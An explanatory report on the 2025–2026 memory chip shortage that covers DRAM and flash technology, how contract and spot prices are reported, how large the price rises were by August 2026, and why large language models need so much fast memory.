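# The memory chip shortage and the surge in DRAM prices, August 2026

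## What kinds of memory are involved, and how are they priced?

Computer memory has been scarce since the second half of 2025 because new data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) take up a large and growing share of global production. By August 2026, several measures of memory prices were four to five times their level a year earlier. Makers of phones, laptops, game consoles and cars now compete for the remaining supply and pass the cost on to their customers, according to *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, an overview from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

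### How DRAM and flash store data

The shortage centers on dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM, the fast memory that holds the programs and data a computer, phone or server is using. A DRAM chip has billions of identical cells, each made of a capacitor, which can hold a tiny electric charge, and a transistor, which acts as a switch between the capacitor and the chip's wiring. By convention, a charged capacitor stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. To write a bit, the chip switches the transistor on and fills or drains the capacitor. To read a bit, it switches the transistor on and senses the charge, then writes the value back because reading disturbs the charge.

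The charge also leaks away on its own, so a control circuit has to read every cell and restore its charge many times a second. Engineers call this refresh, and the word "dynamic" in DRAM's name refers to it. When the power fails, refreshing stops and the contents are lost.

NAND flash, the other main type of memory chip, keeps its contents without power. In the classic design, each cell stores charge inside its transistor instead of in a capacitor. The charge sits on a "floating gate" surrounded by insulation and can stay there for years. A flash cell can also hold more than one bit, because the chip can distinguish several amounts of charge. A triple-level cell stores three bits using eight charge levels, and a quad-level cell stores four using sixteen. This makes flash cheap per bit. But flash is far slower than DRAM and its cells wear out with rewriting, so it is used for storage and cannot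 replace DRAM as working memory.

### The product families

Manufacturers turn these two kinds of cell into a range of products. The table draws on definitions in Micron's *Form 10-K* (2025), the annual report of the largest American memory maker, and DRAMeXchange's *FAQ*, a guide from a price-reporting service that traders and journalists use.

| Family | What it is | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| DDR4 and DDR5 | Standard DRAM, older and current generation | Desktop and laptop PCs |
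| Server DRAM (RDIMM) | DDR4 or DDR5 chips on registered modules | Servers |
| Mobile DRAM (LPDDR) | DRAM that runs at a lower voltage | Phones, tablets, cars, some laptops and servers |
| Graphics DRAM (GDDR) | DRAM with high data rates | Graphics cards, game consoles |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | DRAM chips in a stack, beside the processor | AI chips, supercomputers |
| Consumer or specialty DRAM | Mostly older types in small capacities | Televisions, set-top boxes, network equipment |
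| Solid-state drive (SSD) | NAND flash with a controller chip and software | PCs ("client" drives), data centers ("enterprise" drives) |
| eMMC and UFS | NAND flash and a controller in one package | Phones, cars |

DDR stands for double data rate, because the memory transfers data twice per clock cycle. PCs and servers use DDR chips mounted on modules, small circuit boards that plug into the main board. A server module has an extra chip, called a register, which relays commands from the processor so that a server can hold many more modules than a PC.

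An HBM stack joins its chips with vertical connections through the silicon, which give the processor a much wider path to its data than a module can. Micron's 2025 stacks held eight or twelve chips, and its samples of HBM4, the newest generation, held 36 gigabytes each. The industry calls all DRAM other than HBM "conventional DRAM", and many price figures cover only conventional DRAM.

These families share much of their manufacturing, and makers can move capacity from one to another, so their markets are linked. In the summer of 2026, for example, a new Nvidia graphics card had brought less demand for graphics memory than suppliers hoped for, and weak laptop sales reduced it further. Graphics memory prices still rose along with those of other DRAM because makers had moved capacity to other products, according to TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026).

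Units are a common source of error. The industry measures chips in gigabits (Gb) and modules and drives in gigabytes (GB), and a byte is eight bits. Jeong, in *D-RAM and NAND Flash August Fixed Transaction Prices 'Stable'*, reports that in August 2021, well before the shortage, an 8Gb DDR4 chip cost $4.10 under contract and a 32GB server module cost $160. The chip held one gigabyte, so it cost $4.10 per gigabyte, compared with $5 for the module, whose price includes the board and additional chips. Misreading 8Gb as 8GB would make the module seem nearly ten times as expensive per gigabyte as the chip.

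### The manufacturers

Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the world's DRAM. They took 87 percent of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, ranks fourth, with 9.5 percent in the second quarter, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). The Taiwanese firms Nanya, Winbond and PSMC had a little over 2 percent between them. They concentrate on older types such as DDR3 and DDR4, which the big three are giving up.

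CSIS puts the three largest DRAM makers' combined market share at 95 percent, but about nine tenths is a safer estimate because a Chinese competitor has nearly a tenth of the market. HBM production is even more concentrated. *High Bandwidth Memory* (Freed, Pilz and colleagues, 2026) explains that only three companies make it at a globally competitive scale.

More companies compete in flash. Samsung led the market in the second quarter of 2026 with 29.3 percent of revenue, and SK hynix was second, according to DRAMeXchange. Micron also makes flash, and in its annual report it lists Kioxia, Sandisk and the Chinese firm Yangtze Memory Technologies among its competitors.

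### Contract prices

Unlike oil or copper, memory has no public exchange. Most of it is sold under private agreements, so outsiders rely on market research firms to learn the terms. The most widely quoted is TrendForce, a Taiwanese company whose price-reporting division is called DRAMeXchange.

DRAMeXchange defines a contract price as the price a buyer and a seller agree on for a set quantity over a coming period, usually two weeks to a month. For standard DRAM, the buyers are the big PC brands and the sellers are the manufacturers. DRAMeXchange asks both sides, directly or through intermediaries, what they paid or charged, and checks the answers against its own view of the market. Because individual prices are confidential, it publishes only a high, a low and an average. It publishes figures for standard and server DRAM monthly and for mobile DRAM and SSDs quarterly, according to its *Price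 Information Center*.

Contract prices reported in the news are estimates based on interviews, and outsiders cannot check the deals behind them. DRAMeXchange also excludes special terms that sellers grant to a small group of strategic customers, so its average may differ from what the largest buyers pay.

Contract prices, which the Korean press calls "fixed transaction prices", tend to move in steps because many buyers negotiate quarterly. The large changes come in January, April, July and October, and prices are often flat in the months between. In 2021, Jeong reported, the price of the benchmark PC chip rose 5 percent in January, 26.67 percent in April and 7.89 percent in July, and was otherwise unchanged through August. An unchanged price in August therefore means little in an ordinary year, but in 2026 buyers and sellers were still negotiating third-quarter terms when the month began,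 according to TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) of August 5.

HBM makers generally agree prices with customers for a year at a time. Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* (2026) reports that, according to TrendForce, this is why they could not raise prices as fast as the rest of the market. Figures that include HBM can therefore show smaller increases. For the first quarter of 2026, TrendForce forecast that prices would rise 90 to 95 percent for conventional DRAM, but 80 to 85 percent for conventional DRAM and HBM together, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*.

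The shortage has also changed the terms of DRAM contracts. In its report for the year to August 2025, Micron described customers as generally reluctant to commit to long-term fixed prices. Its long-term agreements left price and quantity open to regular renegotiation. By July 2026, several American cloud providers, the companies that run the largest data centers, had signed multiyear agreements that limit how far suppliers can raise prices. TrendForce expected further increases in server DRAM prices to fall mainly on customers without such agreements, and on any extra volumes the cloud providers bought outside their agreements (*Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases*, 2026). The average contract price for server DRAM now combines the prices paid by two groups of buyers, which are changing at different rates.

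### Spot prices

The spot price is the price of chips for immediate delivery. Traders, distributors, smaller manufacturers and module makers such as Kingston and ADATA buy and sell in this market, often through brokers. DRAMeXchange updates its main spot prices three times a day. It bases them mostly on actual transactions and uses bids and offers for chips that rarely trade. It also has its own trading department, which gives it direct knowledge of deals but means that it trades in the market for which it publishes the benchmark.

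DRAMeXchange's guide says that only 5 to 10 percent of DRAM output reaches the spot market. That figure is undated and counts output in 2Gb chips, an old size, so the share may be different now. Still, the spot market is small, so its prices react quickly and are easy to read too much into. Spot prices normally rise above contract prices in a shortage, because buyers who have run out will pay more for fast delivery, and fall below them in a glut, when sellers unload stock, sometimes at a loss.

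Spot and contract prices can move in opposite directions. In July 2019 spot prices rose by 24 percent on average, while the contract price of a mainstream 8GB DDR4 module fell by 10.5 percent, from $28.50 to $25.50. TrendForce's *Spot and Contract Prices Split Ways* (2019) explained that manufacturers still had large stocks to sell and the spot market was too small to absorb them.

TrendForce's *Memory Spot Price Update* (2026) of August 19 reported that spot prices were still edging up, but that trading was thin and high prices were putting buyers off. Spot prices based on so few deals can be a poor guide to what a computer maker with a contract pays.

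Reports on the shortage also cite retail prices and export prices. A retail price is what a shopper pays for a module or a drive, including the margins of the module maker and the shop. Export prices come from trade statistics and are averages over many products and contracts, so they can change because the mix of goods has changed.

### Quarterly and yearly changes

TrendForce usually gives price changes from one quarter to the next ("QoQ"). Company results and trade statistics more often compare a period with the same period a year earlier ("YoY"). The difference between the two measures is modest in a calm market, but it was very large in 2026 because the quarterly increases compounded.

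Conventional DRAM shows how this works. Contract prices rose 90 to 95 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and TrendForce forecast a further 58 to 63 percent for the second, according to Tom's Hardware's *DRAM prices predicted to jump 63% in Q2, NAND up to 75%*. In July TrendForce forecast 13 to 18 percent for the third. Setting the price in the last quarter of 2025 at 100 gives the following path:

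| Quarter of 2026 | Change on the quarter before | Price level (last quarter of 2025 = 100) | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90–95% | 190–195 | 90–95 |
| Second (forecast) | 58–63% | 300–318 | 110–123 |
| Third (forecast) | 13–18% | 339–375 | 39–57 |

Quarterly increases compound, so prices would have reached about 3.4 to 3.75 times their starting level in three quarters (1.90 × 1.58 × 1.13 to 1.95 × 1.63 × 1.18), an increase of 239 to 275 percent. Adding the quarterly figures gives 161 to 176 percent, which is much too low.

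The second row is also easy to misread. The percentage increase was smaller than in the first quarter, which headlines could fairly call a slowdown, but the forecast increase in dollars was larger. Even the third quarter's increase of 13 to 18 percent would add an amount equal to between two fifths and three fifths of the late 2025 price.

This total covers only three quarterly rises. A yearly comparison, from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, would also include the rise in the last quarter of 2025, so it would be higher. Yearly figures also go out of date quickly when prices move this fast. The 171.8 percent rise in DRAM contract prices that circulated as news in August 2026 was the yearly change for the third quarter of 2025, before any of the increases in the table.

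Some large percentages measure revenue rather than price. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers*, from November 2026, has a 369 percent surge in its headline. That figure, from the research firm Counterpoint, is the yearly growth in third-quarter DRAM revenue, which reached nearly $200 billion. Revenue was therefore 4.69 times its level a year earlier, while bit shipments, the volume of memory sold, grew by only about 4 percent. If that shipment growth covers the same twelve months, the average price per bit rose to about 4.5 times its earlier level, an increase of roughly 350 percent. Confusing revenue with price makes little difference here because volume hardly changed, but it would be a serious error in a year when shipments grew by 50 percent.

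## How much had prices risen by August 2026?

By most measures, DRAM prices in August 2026 were four to six times their level a year earlier. The outdated figure of 171.8 percent is much smaller and appears to describe only one aging type of chip.

### The origin of the 171.8 percent figure

The 171% figure reached the English-language press in the first week of November 2025. Tom's Hardware's *DRAM prices skyrocket 171% year-over-year, outpacing the rate of gold price increases* credited it to CTEE, the website of Taiwan's *Commercial Times*, and described it as the yearly rise in DRAM contract prices "as of Q3 2025". Slashdot's *DRAM Costs Surge Past Gold as AI Demand Strains Supply* repeated the story that week, and Fudzilla's *DRAM surges past price of gold baas* (2025) did so on November 6, also crediting CTEE. TechSpot attributed the figure to TrendForce and specified that it compared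 the third quarter of 2025 with the third quarter of 2024. Both attributions may be right, because CTEE could have taken the figure from TrendForce or calculated it from TrendForce's prices.

The other details in TechSpot's article date from the same weeks. It reports that DDR5 supplies were so depleted that some South Korean manufacturers had halted new orders until later in the month, and that server modules had become 40 to 50 percent more expensive. It refers to 2026 as the year ahead and includes a warning from the module maker ADATA that shortages would continue well into it. In January 2026, *Computer memory DRAM prices surge faster than gold* (Ngo, 2026) still reported the 171.8 percent rise, for the correct quarter, but by August the figure was nearly a year out of date.

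Tom's Hardware's explanation for the third-quarter figure of 171.8 percent cannot be right. It attributes the figure to the compounding of increases it had reported over the autumn, which were 15 to 20 percent in September and up to 50 percent for the fourth quarter. Fourth-quarter increases cannot contribute to a third-quarter figure, and the September increase alone is far too small. Neither Tom's Hardware nor TechSpot specifies which products the figure covers.

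### One chip or the whole market?

The price history of a single PC chip gives exactly 171.8 percent. DRAMeXchange publishes a monthly average contract price for the 8Gb DDR4 chip, which the Korean press uses as its benchmark for standard DRAM. These are its prices in the two quarters:

| Month | Contract price, DDR4 8Gb | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | $2.10 | Calculated from the August price and a fall of about 2% |
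| August 2024 | $2.05 | Calculated from the September price and a fall of 17.07% |
| September 2024 | $1.70 | Press report |
| July 2025 | $3.90 | Press report |
| August 2025 | $5.70 | Press report that mixes contract and spot prices |
| September 2025 | $6.30 | Press report |

The average price rose 171.8 percent, from $1.95 in the third quarter of 2024 to $5.30 in the third quarter of 2025.

Three of the six prices come directly from reports of DRAMeXchange's data. Zuhair's *DRAM & NAND Prices Witness Almost 20% Drop* gives $1.70 for September 2024, after a fall of 17.07 percent, which implies a price of $2.05 in August. The July 2025 price of $3.90 comes from The Asia Business Daily's *DRAM Fixed Transaction Price Surges for Fourth Consecutive Month in July*. The September 2025 price of $6.30 comes from Jang's *Soaring Prices for Legacy DRAM* (2025), which reports an 11.1 percent rise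 to $7.00 in October.

The other two prices need more support. TechRadar's *The price of RAM is falling fast* reports that prices dropped by 2 percent in August 2024. (It calls the chip an 8GB module, the confusion of bits and bytes described earlier.) This suggests a July price of $2.10, because the known prices for this chip in 2024 and 2025 are all multiples of five cents, and $2.10 is the only such price from which a fall to $2.05 rounds to 2 percent. Spot prices in July were similar. Daum's *DRAM prices drop as expectation of upcycle dissipates* reports that a DDR4 chip of this size reached its 2024 high of $2.00 on July 24.

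The August 2025 price comes from The Asia Business Daily, which wrote in late September that DDR4 had started the year at $1.35 and reached $5.70 "last month". The article quotes the figure alongside spot prices without saying which type it is, but it is probably a contract price. The contract price fell by 20.59 percent in November 2024, and a fall of that size from $1.70 gives $1.35, the article's price for the start of the year. Jang also reports seven consecutive months of double-digit increases up to October 2025. September's increase could have reached 10 percent only if the August price was below $5.73, which is consistent with $5.70.

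The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, because the figures agree to the first decimal place and a change of one cent in the July 2024 price would shift the result by about half a percentage point. Comparing single months does not produce the figure, since the yearly rise was 86 percent in July, 178 percent in August and 271 percent in September. This method is still an inference, because the press reports do not show a calculation.

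The price of the DDR4 chip rose much faster than the average price of all DRAM in the third quarter of 2025. The chip's quarterly average rose by about 150 percent from the second quarter, from $2.12 to $5.30. (The second-quarter average is calculated from the June price of $2.60 and the monthly changes given in The Asia Business Daily's *June DRAM Fixed Prices Surge Over 20% for Third Consecutive Month*.) Over the same period, the DRAM industry's revenue rose by only 30.9 percent, to $41.4 billion, according to Evertiq's *Global DRAM revenue jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025). Shipments also grew, so the average price of all DRAM must have risen by less than 30.9 percent.

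PC memory prices as a whole rose even less. TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Aug. 2025* (2025) put the third-quarter increase in PC DRAM contract prices at 8 to 13 percent. DDR5 rose moderately, and DDR4 rose much more because the three largest manufacturers planned to stop making it and their customers were stockpiling. TrendForce says in The Asia Business Daily's *DRAM Prices to Rise Up to 18%* that this had roughly doubled DDR4 prices during the quarter.

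The 171.8 percent figure therefore overstated the rise in DRAM prices when it first appeared, but prices then rose so much that by August 2026 it was far too low.

### PC memory in August 2026

The main measures for the summer of 2026 cover different products and slightly different periods. In the table, a multiple of 5 means the price was five times its starting level, an increase of 400 percent.

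| Product | Type of price | Period | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR4 8Gb chip | Contract | August 2025 to August 2026 | 4.4 |
| DDR4 8Gb chip | Spot | September 24, 2025 to September 2, 2026 | 7.5 |
| DDR5 16Gb chip | Contract | October 2025 to September 2026 | 5.5 |
| Server DRAM | Contract, partly forecast | Mid-2025 to end of 2026 | 6.1 |
| Conventional DRAM | Contract, compounded from quarterly changes | Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 5.0–5.7 |
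| All DRAM, including HBM | Average price per bit | Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | About 4.5 |
| Korean DRAM chips | Export, per kilogram | August 1–20, 2025 to August 1–20, 2026 | 5.0 |

The contract price of a DDR4 8Gb chip reached $25 in August 2026, about 4.4 times its price a year earlier, according to InternetUA's *Оперативна пам’ять стала майже у 5 разів дорожчою за рік* (2026), a Ukrainian report on TrendForce's data. The price was about $13 in March, $16 in April, $20 in May, $21 in June and $24 in July. August's increase of 4.17 percent was small compared with those of the previous year, but the same increase every month for a year would still raise the price by 63 percent.

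In July 2026, this chip's price was 6.2 times what it had been a year earlier, when it was $3.90. The multiple fell to 4.4 in August and 3.9 by October, even though the price had reached a new record of $27.50. It fell because the price had also climbed steeply in the summer and autumn of 2025.

Comparing whole quarters is safer. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* reports that October's price was 5.8 percent higher than September's, which puts September at about $26. The average for the third quarter of 2026 was therefore $25, up about 372 percent from $5.30 a year earlier. The equivalent rise in 2025 was 171.8 percent.

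DDR5 prices started rising later than DDR4 prices but then rose faster. In September 2025, The Asia Business Daily reported that the spot price of a 16Gb DDR5 chip had risen only 1.21 percent in a month. The chip's contract price then rose 5.5-fold, from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar, while the price of the DDR4 chip rose 3.7-fold. DDR4 prices therefore overstated the market's rise in 2025 and understated it a year later.

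Spot prices rose the most. TrendForce (2025) reported a spot price of $5.947 for the DDR4 8Gb chip on September 24, 2025, slightly below that month's contract price. By September 2, 2026, the spot price was $44.57 (TrendForce, 2026), 7.5 times as high and about 78 percent above the August contract price. The increase reflects both the general rise in prices and a change from a small discount to a large premium for immediate delivery. Few buyers paid the higher price, because spot trading was limited and only some DDR4 chips were attracting real orders.

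### Server memory and the market average

Contract prices for server DRAM rose by 64 percent in the second half of 2025, and TrendForce expected them to rise a further 270 percent in 2026 (*South Korea’s DRAM Prices Reportedly Soar 12.5-Fold*, 2026). Together, these increases would make the price about six times its mid-2025 level (1.64 × 3.70 = 6.07).

This multiple covers a year and a half and includes a forecast for the last months of 2026. TrendForce expected DDR5 server memory prices to rise only 3 to 8 percent in the fourth quarter. Without that increase, the multiple is 5.6 to 5.9 for the third quarter of 2026, still measured from mid-2025. Server prices also rose during the third quarter of 2025, so the change over exactly one year would be somewhat smaller.

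The broadest measure is the average price per bit of all DRAM. The multiple of about 4.5 calculated earlier from Counterpoint's figures assumes that shipments grew by about 4 percent over the year. However, TechRadar's wording is unclear about whether that growth was over the year or the quarter. The multiple would be 4.3 if shipments grew by 10 percent over the year, and 3.9 if they grew by 20 percent.

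TrendForce's estimates also support the revenue growth used in the calculation. The firm put DRAM revenue at $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $97 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Growth of 59.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, as reported by Evertiq, and 24.5 percent in the third brings revenue to about $193 billion. That is 4.65 times the revenue a year earlier, close to Counterpoint's figure of 4.69.

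Counterpoint put the average price of all DRAM at $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter of 2026. Its research director, MS Hwang, wrote in October that prices had once been 20 to 30 cents, but TechRadar gives no date for those prices, so they are little help in measuring the change over one year. A 4.5-fold rise over the year implies a price of about 42 cents in the third quarter of 2025. At the peak of the previous boom, in 2018, server modules cost about $1 per gigabit. The 2026 average was almost double that, although it covers all DRAM, not just server modules.

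The average was also well below the price of PC chips, probably in part because it includes large volumes sold under long-term agreements that limit price increases. In September, DDR5 cost $3.00 per gigabit ($48 for a 16Gb chip), and DDR4 cost about $3.25. HBM also slowed the average's growth. HBM prices were lower in the second quarter than a year earlier because HBM3E, the existing generation, had become cheaper and HBM4 was late, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26*. In the third quarter, HBM revenue was nearly double that of a year earlier, but its share of total DRAM revenue fell because sales of other DRAM grew faster.

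### Export prices and the comparison with gold

South Korean DRAM exports, excluding modules, averaged $92,183 per kilogram in the first 20 days of August 2026, 401 percent more than a year earlier. This price comes from customs data rather than interviews with buyers and sellers. TrendForce took these figures from Chosun Biz, a Korean business newspaper, which cited the Korea Trade Statistics Promotion Institute. The value of the exports rose by 504.8 percent, to $9.8 billion. Value rose faster than price because the exported weight grew by about 21 percent, to roughly 106 tonnes.

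Price per kilogram is a poor guide to the price of memory because buyers pay for capacity. A 16Gb chip holds twice as much as an 8Gb chip and can weigh about the same, so replacing every 8Gb chip with a 16Gb chip at the same price per bit could roughly double the price per kilogram. A shift toward more expensive types of DRAM would also raise it, even if no customer paid more for the same memory.

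Chosun Biz considered whether higher-capacity chips could explain the rise in Korean export prices per kilogram, which had reached 12.5 times their low of three years and seven months earlier. The capacity of a mainstream chip had doubled from 8Gb to 16Gb over roughly that period. Even if every exported chip had doubled in capacity, that would explain only a factor of 2 and leave a rise of more than sixfold. The effect should be smaller over a single year, and export prices per kilogram were 5.0 times their August 2025 level, close to the multiples for contract prices.

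The 2026 version of a popular comparison with gold also uses export prices per kilogram. According to Chosun Biz, a kilogram of Korean DRAM was worth about 620 grams of gold in August 2026, so DRAM was still cheaper than gold by weight. But its price had risen 12.5-fold since its low point, while gold had risen 2.4-fold over the same period. That starting date makes DRAM's rise look larger because it marks the bottom of a slump in memory prices.

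The 2025 version used the 171.8 percent figure and did not mention weight. TechSpot and Tom's Hardware compared the yearly rise in DRAM contract prices with the rise in gold and found that DRAM had risen more. Fudzilla then claimed in its headline that DRAM had passed the price of gold, which confuses growth with price. The comparison also used what was probably the price of one discontinued chip, whereas gold is a uniform metal.

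### Quarterly forecasts and results

TrendForce's quarterly figures show when most of the increase happened and how much it surprised forecasters. The table covers conventional DRAM contract prices unless another product is named. All changes are from the previous quarter.

| Quarter | First forecast | Revision | Reported result or latest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth, 2025 | Up to 18% (September 24) | PC DRAM: 25–30% (October 31) | 45–50% |
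| First, 2026 | 55–60% (January 5) | 90–95% (February 2) | 93–98% |
| Second, 2026 | 58–63% (March 31) | – | Server DDR5: 53–58% |
| Third, 2026 | 13–18% (July) | PC DRAM: 18–23% (by early September) | 13–18% (estimate, October) |
| Fourth, 2026 | 10–15% (October) | 10–15% (November 18) | Samsung, all DRAM: about 20% (press report, December) |

The early forecasts were much too low. In September 2025 TrendForce expected DRAM prices to rise by up to 18 percent in the fourth quarter. That figure probably included HBM, since The Asia Business Daily's headline attributed the rise to demand for HBM and server DRAM. At the end of October TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Oct. 2025* (2025) raised the forecast for PC DRAM to 25 to 30 percent. Jang reported that by then SK hynix had agreed with its customers on increases of 20 to 25 percent, and Samsung was asking for 40 percent. TrendForce later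 put the quarter's increase at 45 to 50 percent for conventional DRAM, or 50 to 55 percent with HBM.

On January 5, 2026, TrendForce's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26* (2026) predicted that DRAM prices would rise 55 to 60 percent in the first quarter. On February 2, TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) raised the forecast to 90 to 95 percent. PC shipments in late 2025 had exceeded expectations, and even large PC brands with guaranteed supplies were running down their stocks. TrendForce now expected PC DRAM prices to more than double in the quarter and server and mobile DRAM prices to rise by around 90 percent each, all of which would be record increases.

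Even the revised forecast was slightly low. TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026) put the actual increase at 93 to 98 percent. After two quarters, prices were 2.8 to 3.0 times as high as at the start, whereas a buyer who relied on the top of the September and January forecasts would have budgeted for 1.9 times (1.18 × 1.60).

TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) forecast that contract prices would rise 58 to 63 percent in the second quarter. Later data are broadly in line with this forecast. DDR5 server memory prices rose 53 to 58 percent, and DRAM industry revenue rose 59.5 percent. Revenue grew 63.4 percent at Samsung and 65.5 percent at Micron, but only 37.9 percent at SK hynix. HBM made up a larger share of SK hynix's shipments than of its rivals', so the company's average price rose less,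 according to Hartware's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26*. Revenue grew 68.3 percent at Nanya and 75.8 percent at Winbond, Taiwanese makers that sell older chips.

By August 2026 the fastest part of the rise was over. In July, TrendForce forecast that DRAM prices, excluding HBM, would rise 13 to 18 percent in the third quarter, and its October estimate was the same. Between those dates, it raised its forecast for PC DRAM from 15–20 to 18–23 percent. With HBM included, the October estimate was 8 to 13 percent, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

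Compounding the quarterly changes puts conventional DRAM prices in the third quarter of 2026 at between 5.0 times (1.45 × 1.93 × 1.58 × 1.13) and 5.7 times (1.50 × 1.98 × 1.63 × 1.18) their level a year earlier. This range is somewhat uncertain because the second-quarter factor is a forecast and the third-quarter factor is an estimate. Counterpoint's multiple for all DRAM is lower, at 4.5, as expected when HBM prices lag behind those of conventional DRAM.

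In the fourth quarter, HBM began to push the average increase up. TrendForce forecast increases of 10 to 15 percent for conventional DRAM and 15 to 20 percent with HBM included. It repeated the 10 to 15 percent forecast in Seoul on November 18, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). In December, TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Raises 4Q DRAM Prices by Around 20% QoQ* (2026) relayed a report that Samsung, the biggest manufacturer, had raised prices by around 20 percent from the previous quarter, led by HBM and server DRAM. Samsung's figure includes HBM, so it is comparable to the 15 to 20 percent forecast and is at the top of that range.

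If the forecast for conventional DRAM is right, its price in the fourth quarter of 2026 will be 3.8 to 4.4 times the level of a year earlier. That is a smaller multiple than in the third quarter, because the comparison will no longer include the large increase of late 2025, but the price itself will be higher. Price growth slowed, but Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reported in late October that shortages were getting worse as manufacturers continued to restrict shipments.

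## Why do AI systems need so much memory?

Data centers will take roughly 70 percent of the world's memory output in 2026, according to a projection in CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, need memory for two main things while they run: the model's weights, which all users share, and a cache of intermediate results, which grows with every conversation. The processor has to reread both for almost every word the model writes, so the memory has to be fast as well as large.

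### Weights

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, which multiply it by large tables of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed afterward. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

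The memory needed to store a model's weights is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used for each. A model with 70 billion weights needs 140 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, 70 GB at 8 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits. Singh (2026) points out in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* that 140 GB is more than the 80 GB of memory on Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022. The largest models are far bigger, and one with 2 trillion weights needs 1,000 GB even at 4 bits.

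Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which divide most of their weights into groups and use only a few groups for each token. This reduces the arithmetic and the amount of data to read, but not the memory needed to hold the model, because the next token may need different groups.

Training takes more memory per weight than using a finished model, because the system also has to store a proposed correction for each weight and, usually, running averages of past corrections.

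### The key-value cache

Each layer also relates the current token to earlier ones, a step called attention. The model calculates three short lists of numbers for every token, known as its query, key and value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens. The better a key matches, the more of that token's value the model mixes into its result.

The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the system stores them instead of calculating them again. This store is the key-value cache, or KV cache. Its size follows from the model's design:

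Cache size = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The factor of 2 is there because the cache holds both keys and values. A layer makes several comparisons in parallel, and each key-value head supplies one set of keys and values for them. The head dimension is the length of each key or value list.

Llama 3 70B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. At two bytes per number, the formula gives 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB per token. A text of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, needs 33 GB. A million tokens would need 328 GB, more than the combined memory of four H100s.

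The table shows results from the same method for other models, using the dimensions Singh lists. The figure for GLM-5.2, a recent open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, comes from *FlashOffloading* (2026).

| Model | Layers | Stored per layer for each token | Cache per token | Cache for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8 keys and 8 values | 0.13 MB | 13 GB |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 8 keys and 8 values | 0.33 MB | 33 GB |
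| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 8 keys and 8 values | 0.52 MB | 52 GB |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 60 | One compressed list of 576 numbers | 0.07 MB | 7 GB |
| GLM-5.2 | – | Compressed list | 0.095 MB | 9.5 GB |

A model's design affects how much memory it needs per token more than its size does. Llama 2 13B is older and much smaller than Llama 3 70B, but it needs more memory per token (0.82 MB) because it has 40 key-value heads in each layer. DeepSeek-V2 and GLM-5.2 use a method called multi-head latent attention, which replaces the separate keys and values with one compressed list. DeepSeek-V2 therefore needs 60 layers × 576 numbers × 2 bytes = 69,120 bytes per token.

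Longer texts have more than used up these savings. When Meta released Llama 3 70B in 2024, the model accepted about 8,000 tokens, so a single conversation's cache could not exceed 2.7 GB. GLM-5.2 needs less than a third as much memory per token, but at a context of a million tokens its cache takes up 97.5 GB, according to *FlashOffloading*. (Context means all the text a model has in view, including its own output.)

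### Why memory speed limits output

In the first stage of answering a prompt, called prefill, a language model can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel, so the chip uses each weight it fetches from memory for thousands of tokens. In the next stage, decoding, the model produces its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. The weights are too large to stay in the small, very fast memory inside the processor, so the chip has to fetch them again for each token.

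This sets an upper limit on speed for a single user:

Tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Bandwidth is how much data memory can deliver per second. If a model has 70 GB of weights and the memory delivers 8 TB per second, the chip can read the weights 114 times a second (8,000 ÷ 70), so it can produce at most 114 tokens per second. The chip also has to read the cache, which brings the total to 103 GB per token for a cache like Llama 3 70B's with 100,000 tokens of context, and lowers the limit to 78 tokens per second.

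The arithmetic takes much less time than reading the weights. Each weight needs about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so 70 billion weights need 140 billion operations. By Singh's figures, an H100 can perform 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second and read 3.35 TB per second. It would need 0.14 milliseconds for the arithmetic but 21 milliseconds to read 70 GB of weights. As *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) explains, most of a data center chip's arithmetic units are idle during decoding. *FengHuang* (2025) found that Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model, needs roughly 100 times as much data per operation in decoding as in prefill.

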